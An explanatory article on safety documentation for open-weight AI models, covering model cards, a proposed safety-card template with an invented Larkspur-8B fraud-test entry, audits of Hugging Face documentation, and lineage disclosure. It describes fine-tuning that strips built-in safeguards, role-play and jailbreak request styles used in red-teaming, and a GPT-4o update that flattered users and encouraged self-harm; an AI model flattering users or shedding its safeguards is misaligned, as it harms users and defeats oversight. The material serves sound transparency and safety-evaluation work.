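# Safety documentation and public communication for open-weight AI model releases

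## Open-weight models and the documents published with them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to an input. Most of the open language models examined in *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a survey of scientific papers, have between 7 billion and 70 billion weights. Training is the expensive part of making a model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. Someone who downloads finished weights pays none of that and needs only the hardware to run them. Developers usually publish documents with the weights, from a short model card to a long risk assessment, and outsiders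 rely heavily on these documents to judge what a model can do and what could go wrong with it.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. It takes far less data and computing power than the original training, so small teams can afford to adapt models to legal drafting, for example, or to a language that large companies neglect. Developers also use further training to teach a model to refuse requests for help with a crime or a weapon. These refusals are built-in safeguards, which are part of the weights and are downloaded with them. Guardrails are the filters and monitoring that run around a model in a hosted service, such as programs that scan each question before the model receives it or check the answer. A download of the weights does not include them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider it valuable for developers to publish filters with the weights,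 in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, but anyone running the model can switch those filters off.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

People can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, such as a chat website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. At the first level, no outsider can use the model. The next three offer access through chat applications, APIs, and APIs that allow some fine-tuning. The fifth is the plain open-weight release, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. At the sixth, the developer also publishes the training data and code but restricts how people may use them, as the research collaboration BigScience did with its model BLOOM. At the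 seventh, everything is available without restriction.

The term "open-source" properly belongs to that far end, though people disagree about where it begins. Miller and colleagues require open weights and code, adequate documentation of the training data, and a licence that lets people use, study, modify and share the model freely. Meta's Llama models do not meet this standard because Meta keeps the training code private and attaches restrictive licence terms. Many people consider a model truly open-source only if its developer shares the training data and training code. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, describes this level of openness as uncommon. Companies use the term more loosely. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, calls its approach open-source in a public explanation of how its models work.

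An outsider with only a model's weights can study what the model does but cannot see how it was trained, so a reader of the release documents has to take the developer's account of it on trust.

### What changes after the download

A company that hosts a model can watch for abuse, limit how much anyone uses it, close accounts, update safeguards or shut it down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for restricting access to the most capable systems, lists these powers and notes that a developer has none of them over a downloaded copy. As a result, nobody can recall an open-weight release, anyone can modify the model, and the developer cannot see how people use it.

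Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to show why open-weight models are hard to recall. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which went on to reach more than 3 million downloads a month and which it could not withdraw in the same way. GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites that host model files, can take a model down, which stops many casual users from finding it but does not remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. A host can fix a closed model for everyone at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026)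 calls such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The safety evidence therefore has to exist before the release, since a developer who later finds that a card understated a danger can correct the card but cannot take the model out of circulation.

Modification undermines documents in a different way, because people may run a model that differs from the one the developer tested. Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removing them laborious. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets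 accidentally weakened a model's safety training.

The number of people who can remove safeguards depends on the model. Many users have neither the skill nor a reason to do it, and the largest models need costly equipment. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight high-end graphics processors, or about $200,000 of hardware before the cost of servers. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open-weight models is mainly a danger from well-resourced actors. This is only partly reassuring, because a single group with the money can modify a model and share the result, and smaller models run on a personal computer.

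Readers can therefore learn little from a refusal rate measured on the original weights about what a determined downloader could get from the model. They can learn even less from a test run through a hosted service, whose guardrails may have blocked the worst answers. DeepSeek acknowledged the second problem in a risk policy it published on 3 December 2026. 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the company now assesses open-weight release separately from its website and API, and that it leaves out the service's guardrails when it tests any model whose weights it plans to publish.

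When people run a model on their own machines, its developer can see almost nothing of how they use it. Miller and colleagues note that no outside organisation can limit or oversee that use unless the user chooses to run the model on someone else's infrastructure, such as a cloud platform. The developer cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace an incident to its source. It also does not know who its users are, so it cannot write to them about a fault, and a published document may be the only way to warn them. Researchers also struggle to find out where a model has spread and what effects it has had there, which makes it hard to check, a year later, whether the risks and benefits a developer predicted came about.

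### What openness makes possible

The benefits of open weights come from the same lack of central control. Outsiders who hold the weights can compare a developer's claims with the model's actual behaviour, and they can attack the model with the tools a real adversary would use. A closed model's developer can permit such tests, but it decides who runs them and how far they go. With open weights, people the developer did not choose can check some of the statements in a release document. However, a model can have millions of downloads without anyone looking for a particular flaw.

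The evidence that open weights benefit research is unusually concrete. Miller and colleagues reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models, picked out about 250 that used the models in ways requiring the weights, and compared them with 137 papers that used closed models. They sorted the research into eight kinds of use. Five were possible only with the weights: continuing a model's general training, compressing it, combining it with other models, altering its structure, and measuring its performance on particular hardware. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internal workings mostly required the weights too. Only prompting, which means sending inputs and studying the outputs, did not, and researchers with closed models did almost nothing else. Because Miller and colleagues selected papers for their use of weights, the study shows what weights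 make possible but not how much research would disappear without them. Developers of closed models could narrow the gap by giving researchers deeper access through their APIs, although Miller and colleagues observe that commercial interests discourage this.

Open weights also help safety research. Researchers outside the large companies can mount stronger attacks on a model and interpret it more thoroughly when they have full access to its weights. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online community of open-model users, weighs this benefit against the lack of an "undo button" once weights are public. After DeepSeek released R1, independent groups could do this kind of work on a model close to the best then available.

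Open-weight models also benefit people outside research. A clinic or law firm that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send confidential records to another company, and the model works without an internet connection. Its copy also stays the same, while the owner of a hosted model can change or withdraw it without notice. Security teams can inspect and adapt a model on their own systems when they respond to an attack. New companies can build on published weights instead of paying for their own training runs, which lowers the cost of entering the market and reduces dependence on a few suppliers. However, Solaiman and colleagues stress that a published model is useful only to those who can afford to run it and have good enough documentation to work from. A model that needs $200,000 of hardware is out of reach for a poor university as well as a petty criminal.

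There is less disagreement about these benefits than the public debate over open models suggests. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework jointly for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and so has a stake in the practice. Yet *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which opposes open release of the most capable systems, lists much the same benefits. The dispute is over the strongest models, and open-weight models are getting close to them. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent tests. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* put the gap at only several months.

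### The kinds of document

Seven kinds of document commonly accompany a model or govern its release. Companies use the names loosely, and one file often combines two kinds.

| Document | What it contains | Usual author | Usual readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A short, structured description of a model's uses, tests, limits and risks | The team that trained or modified the model | People choosing a model, researchers |
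| System card | A longer account of a model together with the service around it, including guardrails | The company that runs the service | Researchers, journalists, regulators |
| Technical report | How the developer designed and trained the model, and its test scores | The research team | Other researchers and engineers |
| Risk assessment | A reasoned judgement of how likely and how severe the model's harms are, with the evidence | The developer's safety staff, sometimes with outside testers | Whoever approves the release, regulators, the public if the developer publishes it |
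| Safety framework | Standing rules for what the developer will do when any of its models reaches a set level of danger | The developer's leadership and policy staff | Regulators, investors, the public |
| Acceptable use policy | Permitted and forbidden uses | Legal and policy staff | Users and businesses |
| Licence | The legal terms on which people may use, change and share the model | Lawyers | Businesses building on the model, and their lawyers |

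The system card fits open-weight models least well. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) covers GPT-5.2, a closed model, so OpenAI could describe safety measures that it would operate itself. The developer of an open-weight model can write such a card for its own hosted version, but it does not know what systems downloaders will build. DeepSeek's December policy, an example of a safety framework, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts unreleased models into three risk tiers, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

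### Where model cards came from

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom then worked at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented it at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. They were responding to a series of failures discovered only after companies had put their systems to use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found that commercial face recognition software could not detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made more errors on women with darker skin. Buyers had no way to learn this beforehand, because the documentation, if it existed, rarely described performance in such detail. Makers of electronic components, by contrast, had long supplied datasheets showing how each part performed under different test conditions.

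Mitchell and colleagues wanted something comparable in one or two pages. Their template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are conditions that might change a model's performance, such as the age or skin type of the people it analyses. They asked developers to report results for each group and for combinations of groups, but accepted that developers might not be able to describe the training data fully. Their two sample cards covered a program that detects smiles in photographs and another that detects abusive comments. Each program does a single job, so a developer can say fairly precisely what counts as an error. The template does not fit today's general-purpose models as well, since the same model can write software and answer questions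 about chemistry. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a newer reporting format, points out that the template has a section for ethics but no dedicated place for safety tests or risk assessments.

Hugging Face, the best-known public repository for open-weight models, put the proposal into everyday use. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the card is the README.md in a model's folder, the text file that programmers by convention read first, and that the site displays it on the model's page. Labels at the top record details such as the licence, the training datasets and any earlier model from which this one derives, and visitors can search by them. In 2022 the company published Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook*, with Mitchell among its authors, along with an updated template and a tool for people who do not program. The guidebook expresses the hope that one document could serve developers,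 policymakers and the people a model affects, but concedes that such a document is difficult to write. Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, a lesson in the company's online course, recommends filling in as many sections as possible but tells readers that cards are "not a requirement when publishing models".

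## Model cards: what they should say and what they do say

A model card is informative when readers can check its claims and act on them. The warning "this model may generate harmful content" is true of every language model, so no experiment could contradict it, and it doesn't help anyone choose between two models. A useful card records what the developer tried, under what conditions, and what the model did.

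In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list what developers should report so that readers can check a test result. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their checklist is for benchmarks (fixed sets of questions) that measure abilities relevant to chemical and biological weapons, though most of it would suit any safety test. The checklist calls for the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version, the safety measures active during the test, and the statistical uncertainty of the result. It also calls for a sample question and the score that would have counted as a sign of danger.

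Without these details, a low score is ambiguous. The model may lack the knowledge or have refused to share it, or the testers may have prompted it badly. The difference is crucial for an open-weight model because anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away. McCaslin and colleagues judge only the reporting, so a developer could satisfy them by thoroughly describing a weak test, though readers would at least be able to see that the test was weak.

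Developers often test several versions of a model before they publish one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting proposal separate from the similarly named *EvalCards*, therefore includes questions about whether the tested version differs from the released one and whether the developer ran tests it has not reported. Anyone can repeat a published test on downloaded weights and see whether the results match, but outsiders have no comparable way to discover an unreported test.

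In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card with evaluation details that people can act on. The card accompanied the release of a classifier, a program that sorts images, for finding previously unidentified child sexual abuse material. Online platforms had relied on very few such classifiers, whose makers disclosed little about how well they worked. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), including Margaret Mitchell, lead author of the original model card proposal, argue that child safety teams now have the information they need to use such a system well. A team that knows how often a classifier misses an abusive image or flags an innocent one can decide how many images its staff need to review.

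### A template for open-weight models

Most model card templates predate the problems that open weights create. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a "safety card" for models that people download from public repositories. They assume that nobody controls access, that users will fine-tune and republish the model, and that documentation will get lost. They care more about where a model came from than about what it can do, and they want the card to report how the model behaved under realistic misuse rather than state principles about fairness or explainability.

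A model card is a disclosure made at the time of release. Chae and colleagues want it to open with its limits, including a statement that it does not guarantee safe use. Permitted uses belong in the acceptable use policy and legal duties in the licence. The authors also leave out performance scores unrelated to safety.

The developer next enters the model's name, version and number of weights, says whether it is a raw base model, a chat model or an agent, and lists any tools it can operate, such as a web browser or a file system. A model that can run code can do damage that a text-only model cannot. The developer also places the training run in one of three bands according to the computing power it used, lists intended and discouraged uses, and ticks assumptions about deployment, for instance that nobody will monitor or rate-limit use.

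The lineage section, which Chae and colleagues call "heritage", can cover the influence of other models as well as the base model and its version. A developer may train on text that another company's model generated, or use that model to judge answers during training. The new model can then pick up the other's refusal patterns even if they share no weights. In this section, the developer names any such influence, estimates its share of the training data if it can, and says what it cannot verify.

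A further section covers how the developer trained the model to behave safely. The developer states whether it used each of seven methods, from fine-tuning on example answers to filters added afterwards, and for most of them whether people or an AI system supplied the feedback. If an AI system did, the developer names it and gives the share of its judgements that people checked. The developer also states who did the red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model, when they did it, and whether their findings changed the final version. A reader can use this to guess where the safety training is thin. If one model graded another's answers and nobody checked the grades, both may have the same blind spots.

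The section on operational behaviour holds most of the evidence. Chae and colleagues list five ways of making a harmful request: directly, in paraphrase, as role-play or fiction, by gradual escalation over several turns, and with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). The developer records how the model responded to each. In their sample entry, the model refuses 95% of direct requests and offers an alternative. Below the results, the developer gives the size of the test set, the date, and whether a person or a model judged the answers. Shorter checklists cover medical, legal and financial advice, self-harm, child safety, bias, and tricks such as putting the request in code or another language.

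In that section, the developer also says whether it has confirmed by testing that fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards, how many hours that took, and which method worked best. These details are included only because the weights are public. They may be the most important ones on an open-weight model's card, though a company with a closed model could reasonably leave them out.

The developer then lists known failures, with the instruction to "be specific", and anything it did not test. It can tick common gaps, such as other languages or use with tools, and say where limited resources restricted testing. The list of untested areas deserves more attention than it usually gets, because readers tend to assume that the developer looked for any hazard the card doesn't mention and found nothing.

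The remaining fields cover later changes to the model and how to report problems. The findings apply only to the exact release that the developer tested, and anyone who publishes a modified version is supposed to re-run the safety tests and update or replace the card. The developer supplies a contact for safety concerns, a procedure for reporting flaws, the date of the last update, and links to the use policy and licence. Chae and colleagues designed the card to be compatible with the European Union's documentation form for general-purpose models.

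The template does not always meet its own standard. Much of the section on behaviour consists of tick boxes, and a tick beside "Refuses suicide method requests" has nearly the same defect as a general warning, because it gives no number or conditions and a single refusal could justify it. Chae and colleagues also make benchmark results optional, on the grounds that nobody can fully understand a model's safety without knowing which other systems influenced it. That is a good argument for disclosing lineage but a weaker one for making the results optional, since a school choosing a homework assistant needs to know how often the model gives dangerous advice, whatever the cause. A developer could treat each box as a heading and put a measured result under it.

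### From a warning to a finding

Suppose a company releases a model called Larkspur-8B with this caution on its card: "Larkspur-8B may generate harmful content. Users should apply appropriate safeguards." The company could replace the caution with separate entries for the harms that matter most. The entry below covers fraud. The model and all the figures are invented.

| Part of the entry | What the developer writes |
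|---|---|
| Harm | Help with fraud, such as phishing emails and fake investment offers |
| Model and conditions | Larkspur-8B version 1.2, the released weights, with no filters and default settings |
| Test | Staff wrote 200 requests in English, which are in the model's folder. Testers made each request directly, then again as a scene in a novel |
| Scoring | A second model, named in the folder, judged whether each answer would be useful to a fraudster. Two people reviewed 100 of the 600 answers from all three rounds of testing and agreed with its verdict on 94 |
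| Result | The model helped with 8 of 200 direct requests (4%; 95% confidence interval 2% to 8%) and 62 of 200 fictional ones (31%; 25% to 38%) |
| Result after fine-tuning | Staff fine-tuned the model on 1,000 harmless questions and answers, which took 40 minutes on one graphics processor. It then helped with 142 of 200 direct requests (71%; 64% to 77%) |
| Known failures | Requests for an email or letter by a fictional character accounted for 41 of the 62 failures in the novel test |
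| Not tested | Other languages, longer conversations, use with a web browser, fine-tuning intended to remove the safeguards |
| Date | 3 to 7 November 2026. Staff will repeat the test for version 1.3 |

Anyone with suitable hardware can check this entry by downloading version 1.2 and running the same 200 requests. If the model helps with 40 of the direct requests, the developer should explain the discrepancy. A second tester who got 6% would not have found an error, because that result falls within the reported confidence interval.

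Different readers can act on different rows. A bank building a customer assistant learns that it should add its own filter rather than rely on the built-in safeguards if customers can steer the conversation into fiction. A company that plans to fine-tune the model on its own records learns that harmless training can undo much of the safety training, so it needs to test the result. A researcher might start with the untested languages. Comparing Larkspur with a rival is harder, because if the rival's developer wrote a different set of 200 requests, a lower percentage could mean only that those requests were easier to refuse.

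The entry also shows how a developer can mislead without writing anything false. If the developer had published only the 4%, the figure would have been accurate, but most readers would have concluded that the model is safe against fraud. People who want to misuse the model, or who merely adapt it, are likely to get results like the 31% and the 71%.

Fraudsters can read such detail too. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper on AI-made child sexual abuse material, describes how a card that helps well-meaning people find a well-protected model also helps offenders find a vulnerable one. The extra help is probably small for ordinary fraud, because asking for a piece of fiction is a familiar trick, but it could be serious for biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave dangerous details out of the public document,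 give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about them. The public then can't check the claim directly, but someone outside the company has seen the evidence.

The paper on abuse material also points out that disclosure achieves little unless the decision to release depends on what the developer discloses. Filling in a model card gives a developer a natural moment to review its safeguards, but nothing currently stops the developer from recording that it has none and publishing the weights anyway.

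### What audits of published cards have found

Chae and colleagues collected the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and found that 498 (99.6%) had model cards and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields. Licences were somewhat more common than safety fields, and use policies were much rarer.

More surprisingly, Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the depth of its documentation, which they measured by counting safety and governance keywords. The R-squared was below 0.01, meaning that downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in depth. This is surprising because a model with more users would presumably draw more complaints about gaps. The developer's identity predicted depth much better. Meta's and Google's cards contained many of the keywords, those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few, and cards from the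 same company tended to have similar wording. Documentation seems to depend more on house style than on demand from users, so a high download count is not good evidence that a model's documents are thorough.

The audit by Chae and colleagues searched each card for keywords taken from a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This method can count a card as covering a risk it never mentions. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes "nuclear" and "weapon", but also any word beginning with "capabilit". The list for information security includes "malware" and "phishing", but also "capabilities" and "availability". A card that claims "improved coding capabilities" therefore counts towards both categories, even if it mentions no risk. These were the two most common categories in the audit, with 288 models for information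 security and 256 for weapons risks, and the only two whose keyword lists cover the word "capabilities". Similarly, "synthetic" is on the list for obscene and abusive content, so a remark about synthetic training data counts towards that category.

Keyword counts are still useful. A card that contains none of these words almost certainly has no discussion of safety, although the developer may have put one in a separate report. Counts also allow comparisons across thousands of documents. They don't show whether the developer ran a test, whether the result was good or bad, or whether the card's statements are true, and a long card will contain more keywords than a short one of equal quality. Since Chae and colleagues measured safety content by keyword, the 75.2% is best understood as an upper limit on the share of popular cards with real safety information. They also found that developers often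 relied on broad disclaimers in the safety sections and gave no test method, observed failures or conditions under which safeguards break down.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, avoided part of this problem by grading depth. They sorted the contents of 100 Hugging Face cards into 11 categories and marked each category as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards had at least some information on the model's architecture, computing needs and test scores. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, but often superficially. They also counted 947 different section names across the cards, including 97 for usage information. This variety helps explain why auditors rely on keyword searches and why their totals depend so heavily on the keywords they choose.

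#### Beyond the most popular models

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest early study, examined 74,970 model repositories that were on Hugging Face in October 2022, before the recent growth of open-weight language models. Only 32,111 of them (about 43%) had a card, but those models received 90.5% of all downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% on limitations, 15.4% on evaluation and 2.0% on environmental impact. About 85% of the environmental sections appeared to come from software that writes part of the card automatically, which suggests that developers report more when software fills in the information for them.

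Liang and colleagues found that popular models had fuller cards. Cards for the 100 most-downloaded models averaged 521 words, against 191 for all cards, and 39% of them had a limitations section. This is compatible with the later audit by Chae and colleagues because the two studies made different comparisons. Liang and colleagues compared the top 100 with the whole population, which included thousands of hobby projects, whereas Chae and colleagues looked within the top 500 and found that more downloads made no visible difference to documentation.

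A model card needs information under its headings, and many have none. Some training software creates a card with the recommended sections and puts "More information needed" in each. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) excluded this filler when they scanned Hugging Face in June 2024 for *Responsible AI in the OSS*. Of 456,545 projects that were ready to use, 15.9% had an evaluation and only 2.2% had documented risks or limitations.

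They then narrowed the sample to projects that met two strict definitions of open-source AI and had published enough detail for statistical analysis. The abstract gives their number as 7,902, but the text and results give 7,092, which fits the paper's other totals. In this better-documented group, 23% reported an evaluation and 7.9% reported risks. Projects with an evaluation had 149.2% higher odds of documenting risks, after adjustment for factors such as team size, popularity and the amount of training data. Odds differ from probabilities, and an increase of this size would raise a 5% chance of documenting risks to about 12%.

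Chakraborti and colleagues found a different relationship among 789 language models from the same group that had entered the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by average score on six benchmarks. A model whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher had 53.4% lower odds of having its risks documented, enough to reduce a 10% chance to about 5%. Companies in this group were also less likely than individuals to document risks. Only about 70 of the models (8.7%) had any risk documentation, and the study cannot show that chasing a high rank causes developers to neglect the card. But it undermines the assumption that the most capable developers will also be the most open about weaknesses. Risk documentation was not significantly more common among medical or financial models than among others, although mistakes in those fields can do serious harm.

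In a more recent and much larger study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a program to extract documentation from 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The program found technical limitations for 16.74% of the models and a safety risk assessment for 9.76%. It found a description for 99.99%, but the researchers found only 211 descriptions (0.22%) with any content beyond placeholder text.

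Some of their other figures look unreliable. The program found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is implausible because Hugging Face recommends that section and many developers fill it in. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the program extracts information may affect which fields appear. Comparisons between groups of models are more reliable, since the same program processed every model. Among text-generating models, 62% of those with both a linked research paper and a named dataset had documented limitations, compared with 7% of those with neither.

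| Study | What they examined | How they measured it | Share with safety-related content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | Keyword search for each section | 17.4% had a limitations section |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable projects, June 2024 | Scan for completed sections, ignoring filler | 2.2% documented risks or limitations |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | Grading for depth | About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially |
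| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | Keyword search | 75.2% had safety-specific fields |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Automated extraction | 16.74% had limitations, 9.76% a safety risk assessment |

The figures range from 2% to 75% mostly because the models and the strictness of the measure differ, so the column isn't evidence of a trend over time. Cards for heavily used models usually contain some safety language, but the typical upload has little or none. The figures fall sharply when auditors require substantive safety content.

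### What leading developers report

Hobbyists and small teams make most of the models on Hugging Face, so low averages there are weak evidence about the companies behind the strongest ones. To examine those companies directly, Casper and colleagues took the ten most-downloaded organisations that had released general-purpose models in 2025 and read the technical reports and model cards for each one's most popular model. They looked for five safeguards that matter particularly for open weights, either because a downloader cannot simply switch them off or because they help people manage the release and track what happens afterwards.

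| Safeguard | What it involves | Models whose documents mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused data curation | Removing dangerous material from the training data | 6 of 10 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Training that makes safeguards harder to remove | 0 of 10 |
| Tampering evaluation | Testing what the model does after someone modifies it | 1 of 10 |
| Staged deployment | Widening access step by step before full release | 0 of 10 |
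| Model provenance | Methods for identifying the model and its descendants later | 0 of 10 |

Even data curation got just one to three sentences in the documents for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, and only IBM's Granite 3.3 had a dedicated section on it. OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only model with a tampering evaluation, which the company described in a separate paper. The documents for DeepSeek-R1, LG's EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five. Casper and colleagues also checked image and video models commonly used to make deepfakes, and found only brief remarks on data curation for two of them, FLUX and Wan2.x.

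Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing, and they did not judge whether the reported measures worked. They also left out ordinary safety training and separate filter models, which several of the companies provide. The review stops in October 2025, more than a year before DeepSeek published its risk policy.

Still, the pattern is informative because these organisations have professional staff and publish long technical reports, which had room to describe a tampering test if they had run one. Casper and colleagues offer three explanations: developers rarely use these safeguards, they use them without writing about it, or effective versions do not yet exist. The third is plausible for tamper-resistant training, which independent testers have repeatedly broken with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. But it does not explain the lack of tampering evaluations,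 since any of these developers could easily fine-tune a model and test it again. OpenAI has done this before release and published the result.

### Does a longer card help?

Chae and colleagues want developers to disclose much more, and they discuss an objection to mandatory disclosure from legal scholarship, which Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). As Chae and colleagues summarise it, labels and privacy notices often fail to inform the people they are meant for, and they help educated readers more than others. They also burden the firms that must produce them, may weaken competition, and can crowd out more useful information.

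In reply, Chae and colleagues argue that the criticism applies mainly to documents for consumers. Most readers of model cards are developers with the training to understand them. The proposed measures are also voluntary, so developers can match the detail to the risk. Chae and colleagues warn that governments may impose stricter rules if voluntary disclosure remains poor. They accept part of the objection, however, and say that a template should contain just enough detail to alert the people building on a model.

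The reply is more convincing for people who read model cards than for people who write them. An engineer at a bank can cope with a long card. But individuals contributed about 88% of the usable projects that Chakraborti and colleagues counted, and most of those people worked alone. The same researchers cite an internal Hugging Face study whose respondents found the risk section the longest and most difficult part of the card. The safety card template has more than a hundred boxes and blanks, many of which require a test. Someone who has spent a weekend fine-tuning a model for recipes will probably leave most of it empty, or tick boxes without checking.

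A basic card takes much less effort. In a small trial by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote cards of roughly 600 words for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers published the cards in two batches and compared downloads in the three weeks before and after. Downloads rose by 29% for the 16 models in the later batch, but the other 26 showed no clear effect, possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday. The evidence that better cards attract users is therefore weak. The trial shows that a knowledgeable person can describe a model quickly from existing information, though the 40 minutes included no new safety testing.

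Useful findings do get lost in model cards, but the cause may be boilerplate rather than detail. Among the 100 most-downloaded models in the study by Liang and colleagues, 89% of the completed limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is "not intended for production". These sentences are easy to write and protect the developer, but readers learn to skip them and can then miss a specific finding that follows. Cutting the boilerplate would make many cards shorter and more useful.

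Developers can also limit a card's length without losing the evidence. Mamirov and colleagues propose a machine-readable common core of 20 to 30 fields for high-impact models, so that a buyer could compare two models without searching through 97 versions of the same heading. McCaslin and colleagues fit their reporting template into three pages. A developer can put the main result and the worst known failure for each serious harm on the card itself and link to the full method, much as the Larkspur entry refers readers to a folder for its 200 requests.

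A large company could reasonably write a dozen such entries for a powerful general-purpose model. The recipe model's developer might need only two: one noting that fine-tuning may have weakened the original safeguards and that nobody has tested them since, and one on whether the model gives unsafe advice about food allergies.

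## Lineage, use policies and licences after the download

The recipe model's developer can warn people that fine-tuning may have weakened the original safeguards, but the warning is much more useful if the model card names the original model. A model's lineage is the record of the earlier models and model-generated data that shaped it. A fine-tuned or compressed model starts from its parent's weights, and a merged model combines the weights of several parents. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate another model's answers.

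These family trees can be large. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found 146 recorded descendants of a single IBM model, Granite 3.1, across five generations. A parent's model card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivative models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". A short card can be adequate if it points to a good one further up the tree, so that pointer is especially important.

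On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the model theirs was derived from in a label called "base_model". *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used this label to estimate that 69% of new derivatives of leading open language models in February 2026 came from Alibaba's Qwen family. A flaw in Qwen's safety training could therefore affect many models, but a search by label would miss those whose uploaders left it blank.

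### When a card omits the ancestors

In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten (2026) published Rakuten AI 3.0, a model optimised for Japanese. The model card names no earlier model, and in its announcement Rakuten (2026) credited only "the best from the open source community". The card lists 671 billion weights, with 37 billion active at a time. Both numbers match DeepSeek-R1, and the Taiwanese technology site Kocpc reported that Rakuten's configuration file named DeepSeek V3, from which DeepSeek built R1. A matching design does not prove that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights, though training such a model from scratch would be very expensive.

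The card's safety section cautions only in general terms that the model may produce biased, inaccurate or unsafe outputs. A buyer who knew of a DeepSeek ancestor could look up other people's test results for it, but would need the exact version to know which legal terms might apply. DeepSeek released the original V3 weights under its own licence, which restricts some uses, but released an updated V3 under the permissive MIT licence in March 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license*, 2025).

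Sellers of closed products also leave out the models they built on. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor executive said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to make the final model. That figure is a poor guide to safety, since a model can keep its parent's refusals through a lot of further training or lose them in a few minutes. For the next version, Composer 2.5, the base is public but the added training data is not, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

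DeepSeek's own disclosure is more informative. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it trained R1 on top of V3-Base, reused some of V3's fine-tuning data, and trained V3-Base on web pages and e-books without adding synthetic data. V3-Base may still have been trained on model-written text, because ordinary web pages now contain a good deal of it.

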